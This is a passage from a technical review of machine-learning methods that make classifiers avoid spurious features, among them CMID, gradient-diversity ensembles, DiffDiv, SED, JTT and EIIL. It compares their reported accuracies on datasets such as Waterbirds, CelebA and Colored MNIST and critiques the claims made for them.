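The proof assumes that the spurious feature follows a single bell curve within each class. Any exceptions to the correlation give it two, which makes the formula only approximate. The conclusion about small $c$ still holds, because any remaining weight on the spurious feature leaves some shared information. The theorem also measures information in the models' raw scores, while training uses nearly thresholded outputs. This is a larger gap between theory and practice, because the raw scores vary within a class even when the correlation is complete, and the thresholded outputs barely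 do.

Unlike the disagreement methods, this approach guarantees invariance under three assumptions: every core feature is too complex for the simple model, core and spurious features are independent given the label, and any complex spurious feature is related to the simple ones. The best main model that shares no information with the simple model is then the invariant predictor that uses all the core features. The assumptions already contain most of this conclusion. A photographer's watermark that matched the label but was unrelated to the background would violate the third assumption, and the main model could use it freely.

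### Are spurious features simpler?

Vasudeva and colleagues checked their central assumption by training small models to predict each feature separately. For Waterbirds, they used backgrounds without birds and birds cut out of their backgrounds. The table gives test accuracy:

| Dataset | Small model | Spurious feature | Core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Linear | 100% (colour) | 86.6% (digit) |
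| Waterbirds | Shallow convolutional | 78.4% | 60.4% (bird) |
| CelebA | Shallow convolutional | 88.3% (gender) | 84.3% (hair colour) |

Full-sized networks reached over 96% on the digits and the birds, so a network with enough capacity can learn both. The small models behaved much as the method requires when trained on the real tasks. The linear model classified 84.9% of the Colored MNIST training images correctly but only 10.7% of the test images, where colour matches the label 10% of the time. On Waterbirds, the small network's accuracy fell from 93.3% in training to 54.9% on test images with balanced backgrounds.

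The evidence is good for two datasets and weak for CelebA, where the features are about equally hard. It also cannot establish a general rule. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) point out in *Predicting is not Understanding* that it would make sense to prioritise colour over shape for traffic signs. If the simple model had learned colour in that case, CMID would discourage the main model from relying on it. Vasudeva and colleagues accept that their definition can class a legitimate feature as spurious, but reply that no method can generalise without some assumption about how the data will change.

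The definition of a simple model also changed between versions. Vasudeva and colleagues (2023) required only that it be much less complex than the networks that do well on the task. The published version adds that it must be unable to reach a small training loss. This helps because the penalty has little effect if the simple model makes no mistakes.

### How weak should the first model be?

On Waterbirds, the researchers compared four first models: a linear classifier, the shallow convolutional network and two pretrained ResNets. The main model had the best worst-group accuracy when the first model was the shallow network. They explain that a linear classifier can't recognise the background well enough, while a ResNet also learns features of the birds, so independence from it discourages the main model from using those features. All four choices beat ERM. On Colored MNIST, a linear first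 model worked better than a more flexible one.

Limiting capacity is therefore another way to obtain the first model that D-BAT needs, one that uses the spurious feature and little else. It can easily go wrong. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2020) reports training a smaller model alone, freezing it and then training a larger one to complement it. The larger model always did poorly, sometimes close to chance. The small models were fairly strong, with up to half the parameters of the large ones, and had probably learned much more than the spurious pattern.

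They trained the two models together instead. The training loss has a main term, computed on the product of the two models' probabilities adjusted for how common each class is, and a small extra term for the small model alone. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the two models' features are independent given the label. Otherwise it counts shared information twice, which raises the loss, so training discourages the models from sharing information. On questions about pictures, where the usual answers differ between training and test data, this method raised the large model's accuracy from 57.7% to 66.1%.

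In the same experiment, the simple feature was partly right. A question that begins "How many" calls for a number, and a model can work this out without the picture. The small model tends to learn this rule along with the misleading ones. Clark and colleagues therefore used it to rule out answers to which it gave an extremely low probability, and accuracy rose to 68.4%. A frozen simple model in CMID could serve the same purpose, but Vasudeva and colleagues discard theirs after training.

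Clark and colleagues also had difficulty when the models fitted nearly all the training labels. On animal photographs with misleading backgrounds, their independence constraint lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 80.0%. They attribute this to one step of their calculation, which becomes unreliable as training accuracy approaches 100%.

### Results

Vasudeva and colleagues compared CMID with other methods on four standard datasets, all with exceptions in the training data. The figures are worst-group accuracies:

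| Dataset | ERM | JTT | CMID | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 84.3% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 75.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 71.5% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 74.8% | 69.9% |

CMID does considerably better than ERM on every dataset but beats JTT only on CivilComments, where it also beats Group DRO, which trains with group labels. The gains come with some loss of average accuracy, which fell from 97.3% to 88.6% on Waterbirds.

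The paper describes CMID as not very effective on CelebA and attributes this to the similar complexity of gender and hair colour. This is odd, because CMID's worst-group accuracy there is 28 points above ERM's, the largest gain of the four. The gain may arise because the penalty works through the simple model's mistakes. Blond men are so rare in the training data that a small network may often misclassify them even if it can recognise blond hair.

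On the original Colored MNIST, CMID reached 68.9% accuracy in the test environment, against 16.4% for ERM and 64.6% for JTT. A classifier that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75%. In a version with a second spurious feature, a small patch whose position follows the label, CMID scored 59.4% and JTT 56.2%. On census records altered so that race and sex predict income one way in training and the opposite way in testing, CMID reached 78.8%, against 31.1% for ERM.

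Other results are less impressive. On Camelyon17, CMID and JTT both reached about 78%, compared with 66.5% for ERM, but CMID's result varied by almost eight points between runs. On a ten-class version of Colored MNIST, CMID reached 87.1%, while ReBias, a method aimed specifically at colour and texture, reached 97.0%. With a vision transformer as the main model on Waterbirds, CMID raised worst-group accuracy only from 67.3% to 70.1%.

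CMID trains only on source labels, but the researchers needed more information to choose its settings. They used validation images or texts with group labels for the four datasets in the table, labelled images from another hospital for Camelyon17, and a validation set balanced across race and sex for the census records.

### Making many models respond to different parts of the input

Two models can give identical answers on every training example and still respond differently to small changes in the input. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) use these responses in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* to distinguish models that fit the labels equally well. Unlike CMID, their method can still penalise similarity between models when the spurious feature is perfectly correlated with the label, and it doesn't require one model to be weaker than the others.

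A model's input gradient lists how much its score would change if each input value, such as a pixel's brightness, changed slightly. For models $g_i$ and $g_j$ at a training example $h$, the penalty is the dot product

$$\delta_{ij}(h)=\nabla_h g_i^\star(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j^\star(h),$$

where $g^\star$ is the score of the class that the model predicts. The training objective adds this penalty, summed over all pairs of models and all training examples, to the models' ordinary losses. The labels fix the models' answers at the training examples, but different gradients make their answers diverge on inputs further away.

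Teney and colleagues tested the method on the four-part images that Lee and colleagues later used for DivDis. In each test set, only one of the four parts still predicts the label. The table shows the best model's accuracy on each test set, averaged over five runs:

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | CIFAR-10 picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 models, no penalty | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
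| 8 models with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 models with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 models with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Only this part predictive in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Without the penalty, models trained from different random starting points all depended on the digit. With it, for each part, at least one model learned something from that part, without any unlabelled target data. Four DivDis heads did better than 32 or 96 of these models on digits, but worse on the other three parts. The networks had only two hidden layers of 16 units, so 96 of them could be trained on a laptop.

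Training the models one after another failed because each new model would use a different pixel of the same digit rather than another part of the image. Training them all together, with a penalty on every pair, worked much better. D-BAT can train its models in sequence because its penalty compares their answers on images where the digit and the vehicle conflict. A model that merely uses another pixel of the digit would still give the same answers on those images.

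Two models with different gradients can still make the same predictions. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness. One model reads the left pixel, with gradient $(1,0)$, and another reads the right one, with gradient $(0,1)$. The dot product of their gradients is zero, but the models agree on every real image. In their 2022 follow-up, Teney and colleagues add a penalty on gradients that point towards changes not found in natural images. They learn which changes are natural from unlabelled images, ideally similar to those the model will see in use, so the penalty partly restores the need for target data.

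*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) reports a similar problem with constraints on networks' internal features. Networks forced to be orthogonal could rediscover the same features in a different order, and ensembles of them did no better on new data than ordinary ensembles. Penalising similarity in how the networks relate examples to one another helped with image classification but not with language modelling.

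### Choosing among 96 models

Teney and colleagues mostly report results for the model that performs best on the test data, as an upper limit on what a selection procedure could achieve. They suggest that a user could choose a model using a small labelled set from the new distribution, or have an expert inspect which part of the image each model uses. Choosing among more models requires more labels. If the best model leads by ten percentage points, Lee and colleagues' formula gives 1,651 labels for randomly chosen examples with 96 models, compared with 877 with two.

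The gains on photographs were small. In one dataset, the training images show six activities in typical places and the test images show the same activities in unfamiliar places, such as climbing on rock and then on ice. The accuracy of the best of 64 models rose from 64.9% to 67.1% with the penalty. Two existing penalties that do not compare models, one on the size of the gradients and one on the size of the scores, each reached 67.0%, so diversity may have contributed little to the gain on this dataset. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the best model's accuracy on an unseen style rose from 82.9% to 84.2% on average.

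For both datasets, the researchers trained only small classifiers on top of a fixed ResNet. Pagliardini and colleagues object that if simplicity bias has made such an encoder discard a feature, no classifier on top of it can recover that feature. The objection doesn't apply to the four-part images, where the classifiers worked directly on pixels. It is strongest for PACS, where the researchers first fine-tuned the encoder by ERM on the training styles. For the activity photographs, they used a standard pretrained encoder that had not been trained on the misleading link between activities and places. In Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer experiments, ERM encoders lost the core feature only when the spurious correlation was complete and the core feature was much more complex than the spurious one, which is when a second model is most needed.

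## Making the examples to disagree on: diffusion images and hard training images

D-BAT, DivDis and ACE need images with mismatched backgrounds, such as waterbirds on land. A developer may only have photographs of waterbirds on water, and collecting the mismatched images can be expensive or impossible. Several groups have therefore tried to make the examples for disagreement from the training set itself.

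A generated image of a gull in a forest would be as useful as a photograph of one, because the bird and the background point to different labels. But generation can also produce a distorted image of a gull at sea, which might make the two models disagree without pushing either to rely on the bird.

### Diffusion models that recombine features

The DiffDiv method, from *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023), takes its images from a diffusion model. This is a network that learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into new ones.

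They used coloured shapes, faces from UTKFace and faces from CelebA. In each training set, several features match the label on every image. The shapes have three classes, and the matching features are colour, orientation, size and shape. The face datasets have two classes each, and the matching features are ethnicity, gender and age for UTKFace, and pale skin and an oval face for CelebA. None of the features is marked as the core one, yet all the networks trained by ERM relied on colour for the shapes, ethnicity for UTKFace and pale skin for CelebA.

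The diffusion model trains only on these correlated images, yet for part of its training it generates combinations it has never seen, such as a heart in the wrong colour. To measure how often this happens, Scimeca and colleagues classified the generated shapes with a network trained on all combinations. They distinguish three stages by how long the diffusion model has trained, not by how many denoising steps it takes to draw a sample. At first, most samples show new combinations but hardly resemble the data. In a middle stage, which they call "originative", the pictures look right and fewer of them show new combinations. Eventually the model reproduces the training images almost perfectly, and new combinations become rare.

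The paper observes these stages without deriving them, but a plausible explanation is that the network learns what each feature looks like before it learns which features go together. In a very noisy picture, the overall colour is still visible but the outline is not. A network that has not yet linked the two will choose the outline based on the noise, regardless of the colour. If it ignored the link completely, any two features of the shapes would conflict on two thirds of the samples, and any two features of the faces on half. Further training lowers these shares towards zero. A half is close to the ideal mix rate for DivDis, but the samples cannot reach D-BAT's ideal of 100%.

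Other work on diffusion models fits this account only partly. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) describes nearly the opposite order, in which models first learn the combinations in their training data and then those one change away. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) shows in theory that test loss need not improve steadily early in training. Both papers study how models learn to combine concepts, whereas the new combinations in DiffDiv may be a by-product of incomplete learning.

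Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, rely on the reverse effect. They argue that when at least 95% of the images follow the correlation, a diffusion model given the class label mostly learns the spurious pattern, and they use its output as purified examples of that pattern. This is compatible with the late stage that Scimeca and colleagues describe, but it means a diffusion model trained in the usual way may supply no useful conflicts.

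In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) also strengthened and weakened the correlation in generated images by changing the sampler's settings while keeping the trained model fixed. They hypothesise that fresh noise and the numerical errors of coarse sampling push samples off their usual path and towards rare combinations, while stronger guidance by the class label does the opposite. When the correlation is complete, however, the training data contain none of these rare combinations.

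### A hundred models and 3,000 generated images

Scimeca and colleagues trained 100 small image networks (ResNet-18) together on the correlated data. The loss was the ordinary source loss plus a weight $\gamma$ times a penalty computed on 3,000 generated images, which needed no labels or filtering. They tried five penalties: the mutual information from DivDis, two that push pairs of models apart (cross-entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence), and two that push each model away from the ensemble's average (L1 and L2 distance).

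They then tested each model on images where only one feature still predicts the label, and counted the model as relying on the feature that gave the highest accuracy. The table shows how many of the 100 models relied on a feature other than the favoured one. The figures in brackets are for ensembles that used real images with uncorrelated features instead of generated images. Accuracy is averaged over the models trained with generated images and measured on held-out data with the same correlation as the training set.

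| Penalty | Shapes: models that turned | Accuracy | UTKFace: models that turned | Accuracy | CelebA: models that turned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 0 | 92.0% | 0 | 85.7% |
| Mutual information | 6 (14) | 91.6% | 2 (6) | 82.6% | 0 (0) | 85.7% |
| Cross-entropy | 4 (1) | 85.6% | 6 (29) | 83.6% | 1 (1) | 74.5% |
| Kullback–Leibler | 11 (9) | 78.6% | 6 (24) | 83.7% | 4 (0) | 67.2% |
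| L1 distance | 11 (9) | 78.4% | 23 (38) | 81.6% | 8 (14) | 65.9% |
| L2 distance | 7 (16) | 76.2% | 17 (37) | 75.7% | 9 (12) | 65.0% |

At best, 23 models in 100 switched to a less preferred feature. The abstract describes the method as sufficient to remove dependence on shortcuts, but it did so for only a minority of the models, not for the ensemble as a whole.

The lost accuracy also suggests that many models stopped fitting the labels without learning another feature well. Every feature fits the labels on these held-out images, so a classifier that has learned shape properly should do as well as one that uses colour, but average accuracy was 78%. The counting rule makes this problem hard to see, because a model that is poor at every feature still counts as relying on the one it handles least badly. In *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified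 Visual Tasks* (2023), an earlier workshop version by the same group, 46 of 100 models shifted away from ethnicity under the Kullback–Leibler penalty, but average accuracy was 58.8% on a task where guessing gives 50%.

In the later version, average accuracy on the neglected features rose under every penalty, by 0.5 to 8.2 points, so some models learned something useful.

Generated and real images produced almost the same amount of disagreement, usually within 5% of each other. On UTKFace the amounts were also about the same, but the real images turned between 1.7 and 4.8 times as many models away from the spurious feature. The generated faces separated ethnicity from gender and age less effectively.

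DiffDiv doesn't entirely avoid needing real conflicting images either. Scimeca and colleagues chose $\gamma$ by training on real images with uncorrelated features and measuring diversity on more of them. The best point to stop training the diffusion model also varied, from 100 passes through the data for the shapes to 1,200 for CelebA. They suggest choosing a point that gives high diversity with little loss of ordinary accuracy, which requires training many ensembles but no conflicting images.

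### Disagreeing about hard training images

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, drop the separate dataset altogether. Their method, SED, makes the models disagree on training images that the ensemble currently finds hard. Let $\ell_n$ be the loss of the ensemble's averaged prediction on image $n$, and $\bar\ell_B$ the mean of these losses in the current batch. The image's weight is

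$$\alpha_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell_B^{\,2}}.$$

In a batch of four images with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6, the mean loss is 0.5. The weights are then 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 6.4, so the hardest image receives most of the penalty. The average weight in a batch is always $1/\bar\ell_B$, which is 2 here. While an ensemble is still guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the mean loss is about 6.9 and the average weight is only 0.14, so the penalty stays weak until the ensemble's errors are informative.

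For $M$ models and $N$ images, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SED}} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{n,m}\ell_{n}^{m} + \frac{\lambda}{NM(M-1)}\sum_n \alpha_n \sum_{m<l} A_{ml}(x_n),$$

where $\ell_n^m$ is the loss of model $m$ on image $n$ and $A_{ml}$ is D-BAT's agreement loss for a pair of models. Training treats $\alpha_n$ as a constant, so the models can't reduce the penalty by changing the weights.

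Unlike D-BAT, SED applies the labels and the penalty to the same images, so the two can conflict. If one of two models is certain of the correct label, the loss for a fixed weight is lowest when the other gives that label a probability of $1/(1+\lambda\alpha_n)$. With $\lambda = 1$, this probability is 71% for the easiest image in the example and 14% for the hardest.

Whether hard training images help depends on why they are hard. If both models go by the background, a waterbird on land is hard because both call it a landbird. The label and the disagreement penalty then both push a model towards using the bird. If the correlation is complete, there are no waterbirds on land, and the hard images may instead be dark, mislabelled or ambiguous. Disagreement about those images doesn't show whether a model uses the bird or the background. Rubinstein and colleagues looked for the images on which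 a trained ensemble disagreed most, and one was a cowboy hat drawn in a style that made "comic book" a reasonable answer too.

Two shortcuts make the method fast enough for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Each step compares one random pair of models instead of all pairs, of which there are 10 for five models and 1,225 for 50. The models also share a frozen, pretrained vision transformer and train only their last two layers. With five models, one pass through the data took 53 seconds using a random pair and 585 seconds using all pairs. Training time still grows with the number of models, and a pass with 50 took 2,189 seconds. The paper describes the computation as constant in the number of models, but this is true only of the number of comparisons.

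### Generalisation

The main tests of generalisation use ImageNet-A, photographs selected because standard networks misclassify them, and ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects as drawings, sculptures and the like. The table gives accuracy after averaging the models' predictions:

| Ensemble | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 37.9% | 44.7% |
| 5 models, different training settings | 39.9% | 46.5% |
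| 5 models, DivDis | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| 5 models, D-BAT's loss | 37.8% | 45.2% |
| 5 models, SED | 43.0% | 48.7% |
| 50 models, different training settings | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| 50 models, SED | 50.6% | 53.8% |

The gains from SED are substantial, and it reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 85.4% for a single model, 85.3% for five models and 83.7% for 50. But the gains come from averaging. When Rubinstein and colleagues picked the best individual model for each test, SED only matched the best of the simpler ensembles. It had not produced one classifier with a clearly better rule, which a user hoping to avoid relying on a spurious feature would want.

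It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from disagreement. When the penalty covered all five models at every step, accuracy fell to 37.6% on ImageNet-A and 44.9% on ImageNet-R, no better than a single model. Much of the gain seems to come from the random pairing, which was introduced to save time. Rubinstein and colleagues note that this pairing sometimes creates diversity without any penalty. With a frozen ResNet18 in place of the transformer, SED and an ordinary ensemble both scored 20.8% on ImageNet-R.

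Nobody has marked the core and spurious features in ImageNet, so the more direct evidence comes from a small test on the original Waterbirds. Rubinstein and colleagues trained ensembles of four models and measured worst-group accuracy:

| Method | Source of the disagreement images | Best single model | Averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| D-BAT's loss | Validation set | 78.3% | 78.3% |
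| DivDis | Validation set | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| SED | Training set | 83.5% | 80.6% |

SED improved on ERM without the validation images or random pairing. This is good evidence that hard training images can separate bird from background when the training set, like this one, has exceptions to the correlation between them. It is only weak evidence about training sets where the correlation is complete.

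### Detecting unfamiliar images

Disagreement among the models can also help detect images unlike the training data. Rubinstein and colleagues score each image by taking the highest probability any model gives each class and averaging these values over the classes. If every model gives all its probability to one class, this score is proportional to the number of different classes the models predict.

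They report the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one:

| Unfamiliar images | Best other ensemble | SED | Ordinary accuracy of the SED ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of object (iNaturalist) | 0.971 | 0.977 | 82.9% |
| New kinds of object (OpenImages) | 0.939 | 0.941 | 82.9% |
| Mildly corrupted ImageNet | 0.643 | 0.681 | 1.0% |
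| Severely corrupted ImageNet | 0.861 | 0.894 | 1.0% |

SED is only slightly better at detecting new kinds of object. It does better on corrupted images, but its ensemble is useless as a classifier. The five models gave five different answers for practically every image, including ordinary ones, so corrupted images could be detected only from finer differences in the models' probabilities. Disagreement can evidently improve detection while destroying the models' ability to predict labels.

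### Different subgraphs

*DIVE* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also avoids extra data, by penalising models for overlap in the parts of the input they use. Its inputs are graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms joined by bonds. Each model selects a subgraph, a subset of the connections, and predicts the label from that alone. The penalty for two models is the number of connections both select, divided by the number that at least one selects. Two models that each choose ten connections and share four have a penalty of $4/16 = 0.25$.

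In the test that separates core from spurious features, each graph joins a small motif, which determines the label, to a larger base graph, which is correlated with the label in training but does not determine it. Without the penalty, the selected subgraph matched the true motif with an F1 score of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect. With the penalty, one of two models scored above 0.8 and the other scored about 0.1 because it had selected the base. On test graphs with unfamiliar bases, accuracy was 84.1% with the penalty, 70.1% without it, and 63.8% for ERM. Sun and colleagues chose the better model using validation data from a shifted distribution, but accuracy was still 81.5% when they used ordinary validation data.

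DIVE therefore separates the two features without making any examples. This works because the motif and base occupy different connections. However, the penalty doesn't favor the split between motif and base over other splits. Sun and colleagues note that models can divide a wheel-shaped base into rim and spokes, in which case both rely on the spurious part.

### Blurred images

Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, make their examples by blurring training images. They attach five heads to a frozen spiking network, whose units communicate in discrete pulses to save energy, and train the heads on satellite images of land use. Each training image has a 30% chance of being blurred. The heads learn the labels of the sharp images and are rewarded for disagreeing on the blurred ones, which have no labels in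 training. The researchers chose blur because independently trained networks disagreed far more about blurred images than about rotated ones.

The heads became better at detecting unfamiliar images. With three transformer networks of five heads each, the probability of ranking an unfamiliar image above a familiar one rose from 95.1% to 97.1% on one collection. Classification accuracy hardly changed (98.3% against 98.4%). The paper does not test whether any head stopped using a spurious feature.

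There is little reason to expect blurred training images to work as examples to disagree on. Blurring a photograph of a gull at sea doesn't change the pairing of bird and background, so blurring correlated images leaves the mix rate at zero. Blur also removes fine texture and keeps broad areas of colour, which on Waterbirds would erase much of the bird and preserve the background. The heads can also satisfy the penalty by detecting blur and disagreeing only on blurred images, while still using the background in every sharp photograph.

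## Using the first model's mistakes to infer groups and environments

SED's hard training images help when the label and the disagreement penalty push a model in the same direction. An older family of methods uses only the labels, with no penalty. The first model learns the spurious feature, so the training examples it gets wrong tend to be those that break the correlation, and the second model is trained to classify them correctly. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "be different" supervision.

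Using labelled mistakes is safer than training for disagreement on unlabelled data when the first model is right. If the first model correctly recognises an obvious duck in a forest, D-BAT pushes the second model towards "landbird", whereas a method that looks for mistakes gives the duck no extra emphasis. However, a method that looks for mistakes needs a training set that contains exceptions to the correlation.

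### Giving mistakes more weight

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on coloured digits whose colour matched the digit 99% of the time, then tested them on images where colour and digit were unrelated. Networks trained to name the digit got 50.3% right, compared with 96.4% when the training colours were also unrelated to the digits. Networks trained to name the colour got 99.97% right. The correlation reduced accuracy only when the spurious feature was easier to learn than the core one, and in that case the networks fitted the matching images first.

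Their method, LfF, trains two networks side by side. The first has a loss that exaggerates its early preferences:

$$\ell_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability it gives to the correct label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. With $q = 0.5$, an image to which the network gives the right label a probability of 0.9 keeps 95% of its usual influence, and one at 0.1 keeps 32%. The first network therefore neglects whatever it finds hard. The second network trains on the ordinary loss, with each example weighted by

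$$W = \frac{\ell_1}{\ell_1+\ell_2},$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the two networks' ordinary losses on that example.

*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) simplified this. JTT trains a first model by ERM for a limited number of passes and lists the training examples that model gets wrong. It then trains a second model from scratch, counting each listed example $\lambda$ times and every other example once.

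Take ten training photographs: four waterbirds on water, four landbirds on land, a gull in a forest and a sparrow at sea. A first model that goes by the background gets the last two wrong. Suppose it gives each of its answers a probability of 0.9, and the second model starts undecided, at 0.5:

| Method | Weight of each of the 8 usual photographs | Weight of each of the 2 exceptions | Exceptions' share of the total |
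|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| JTT with $\lambda = 4$ | 1 | 4 | 50% |
| LfF at the start | 0.13 | 0.77 | 59% |

Under ERM, a rule based on the background has an accuracy of 80%. With JTT's weights, its weighted accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing, while a rule based on the bird still has 100%. LfF's weights change during training, and the exceptions' share of the total weight falls to 32% once the second network gives every correct label a probability of 0.9.

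When colour matched the digit on 99.5% of the training images, LfF raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4%, slightly above the 59.7% that Group DRO reached with colour labels. On Waterbirds, JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 78.0% for LfF. JTT seems to work less well when its list of mistakes is updated too often. When Liu and colleagues recomputed the list from the second model's own errors every 10 passes, JTT's accuracy fell to 77.1%, but with an update every 50 passes it was 88.6%. A likely reason is that once a model has begun to use the bird, it makes mistakes for reasons other than an unusual background, so its errors are less useful for finding images with unusual backgrounds.

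The list was also less pure than the ten-photograph example suggests. From the proportions that Liu and colleagues report, the Waterbirds list had about 257 images:

| Group | Images on the list | Images in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 49 | 56 |
| Landbirds on water | 68 | 184 |
| Waterbirds on water | 136 | 1,057 |
| Landbirds on land | 4 | 3,498 |

More than half of the listed images were waterbirds on their usual background, probably because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set and the first model tended not to predict them. Removing these images from the list lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so some of JTT's benefit comes from correcting the balance between the two labels rather than breaking the link with the background.

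### From mistakes to environments

JTT treats an exception as an example that needs more weight. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use exceptions to construct the environments that methods such as invariant risk minimisation require. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, normally by ERM, and freeze it.
2. Split the training data into two environments so that the reference model violates invariance as badly as possible.
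3. Discard the reference model and train a new one on the two environments with an invariant learner.

In the second step, every training example has its own adjustable probability of belonging to the first environment. Gradient ascent changes these probabilities to increase

$$\sum_{e}\left|\frac{d}{dw}\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right|,$$

where $\Phi$ is the reference model's score and $R_e$ its average loss in environment $e$. The derivative measures whether multiplying every score by a common factor would lower the loss. If the model is already as good as it can be in an environment, rescaling its scores cannot help and the derivative is zero.

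Suppose the reference model uses only the background and is 95% confident in every answer. It is right on 95% of the Waterbirds training images. An image it gets right adds −0.15 to the derivative, and one it gets wrong adds 2.80. We can then compare three ways of splitting the data:

| Split | Share of waterbirds among water backgrounds, in each environment | Derivative in each environment |
|---|---|---|
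| At random | 85% and 85% | 0 and 0 |
| Waterbirds in one, landbirds in the other | 100% and 0% | 0 and 0 |
| Background matches the bird, or doesn't | 100% and 0% | −0.15 and 2.80 |

The third split is the one to look for, because no classifier that relies on the background can be optimal in both of its environments. Water always means "waterbird" in the first and "landbird" in the second. A classifier that relies on the bird itself works equally well in both. Creager and colleagues prove that, if the reference model uses only the spurious feature, splitting the data by whether that feature matches the label violates invariance as much as any split can.

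Splitting the examples by label gives equally extreme percentages, but it is useless for the third step because each environment then has only one label to predict. The derivative distinguishes the two splits in this example, because within each label the model is still right 95% of the time, as often as its confidence implies.

If the reference model also uses the bird, the split follows the model's mistakes and only partly follows the background. A duck in a forest that the model classifies correctly tends to be grouped with the ordinary images, and an indistinct gull at sea that it misclassifies may be grouped with the exceptions. If the model fits every training label with near certainty, hardly any split can violate invariance. Creager and colleagues accordingly found that reference models worked better on Waterbirds when they were not fully trained.

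In the worst case, the reference model uses only the core feature. By the same proof, EIIL then splits the data by whether the *core* feature matches the label, and the invariant learner discards that feature. Creager and colleagues produced this failure on Colored MNIST by varying the label noise, which is how often the label contradicts the digit's shape. Colour predicts the training label 85% of the time. At the usual 25% label noise, shape predicts it only 75% of the time, so ERM learns colour and EIIL works. With less than 10% noise, shape is the better predictor, so ERM learns shape and does well, but EIIL fails. EIIL worked at every noise level when the reference model was programmed to use colour.

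At the usual noise level, EIIL reached 68.4% in the test environment, where a shape classifier can achieve at most 75%. Invariant risk minimisation with the dataset's original environments reached 65.5%. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one of those environments and 90% in the other, a much weaker contrast than the inferred split provides. On Waterbirds, with Group DRO as the final learner, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while using the true groups gave 84.6%. On the altered census records, EIIL reached 78.8%, the same as CMID.

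The third step appears to be dependable if the second succeeds. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, added misleading patterns to three text datasets in three ways, making each pattern stronger in one environment than in the other. When the patterns reversed at test time, invariant risk minimisation beat ERM in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 points, but it lost 2 to 12 points on ordinary data. The researchers knew the patterns and used them to build the environments, whereas EIIL has to infer environments without that knowledge.

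### Mistakes on held-out images

A network can memorise a gull in a forest, after which its training error no longer marks the image as an exception. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, avoid this by judging every image with a network that did not train on it. XRM, short for cross-risk minimisation, works as follows:

1. Divide the training data at random into halves and assign one half to each of two networks.
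2. Train each network on its own half, while recording its predictions for the other half.
3. When a network confidently contradicts the label of an image it has not trained on, sometimes replace that label with the network's prediction.
4. At the end, put an image in one environment if either network gets its original label wrong, and in the other environment if both get it right.

For $K$ classes, the chance of replacing a label in step 3 is

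$$\frac{K}{K-1}\left(p-\frac{1}{K}\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the predicted class. With two classes, a prediction at 0.9 replaces the label 80% of the time and one at 0.55 only 10% of the time. Early in training, when both networks are guessing, almost nothing changes.

Replacing correct labels with wrong ones makes the two networks rely more on the spurious feature, which makes their mistakes more useful for inferring groups. Suppose one network has not trained on the gull in the forest and confidently calls it a landbird. The other network then trains on the gull with the label "landbird", which matches the background but not the bird. It learns to rely more on the background, so it makes more such mistakes on the first network's half of the data. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber". Unlike D-BAT and DivDis, XRM pushes its two networks towards the same spurious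 feature, and the classifier meant for use is trained afterwards.

Without this step, ERM networks would correctly classify about half of the worst group, and half of the exceptions would end up among the ordinary images. XRM needed both the held-out predictions and the changed labels to work well.

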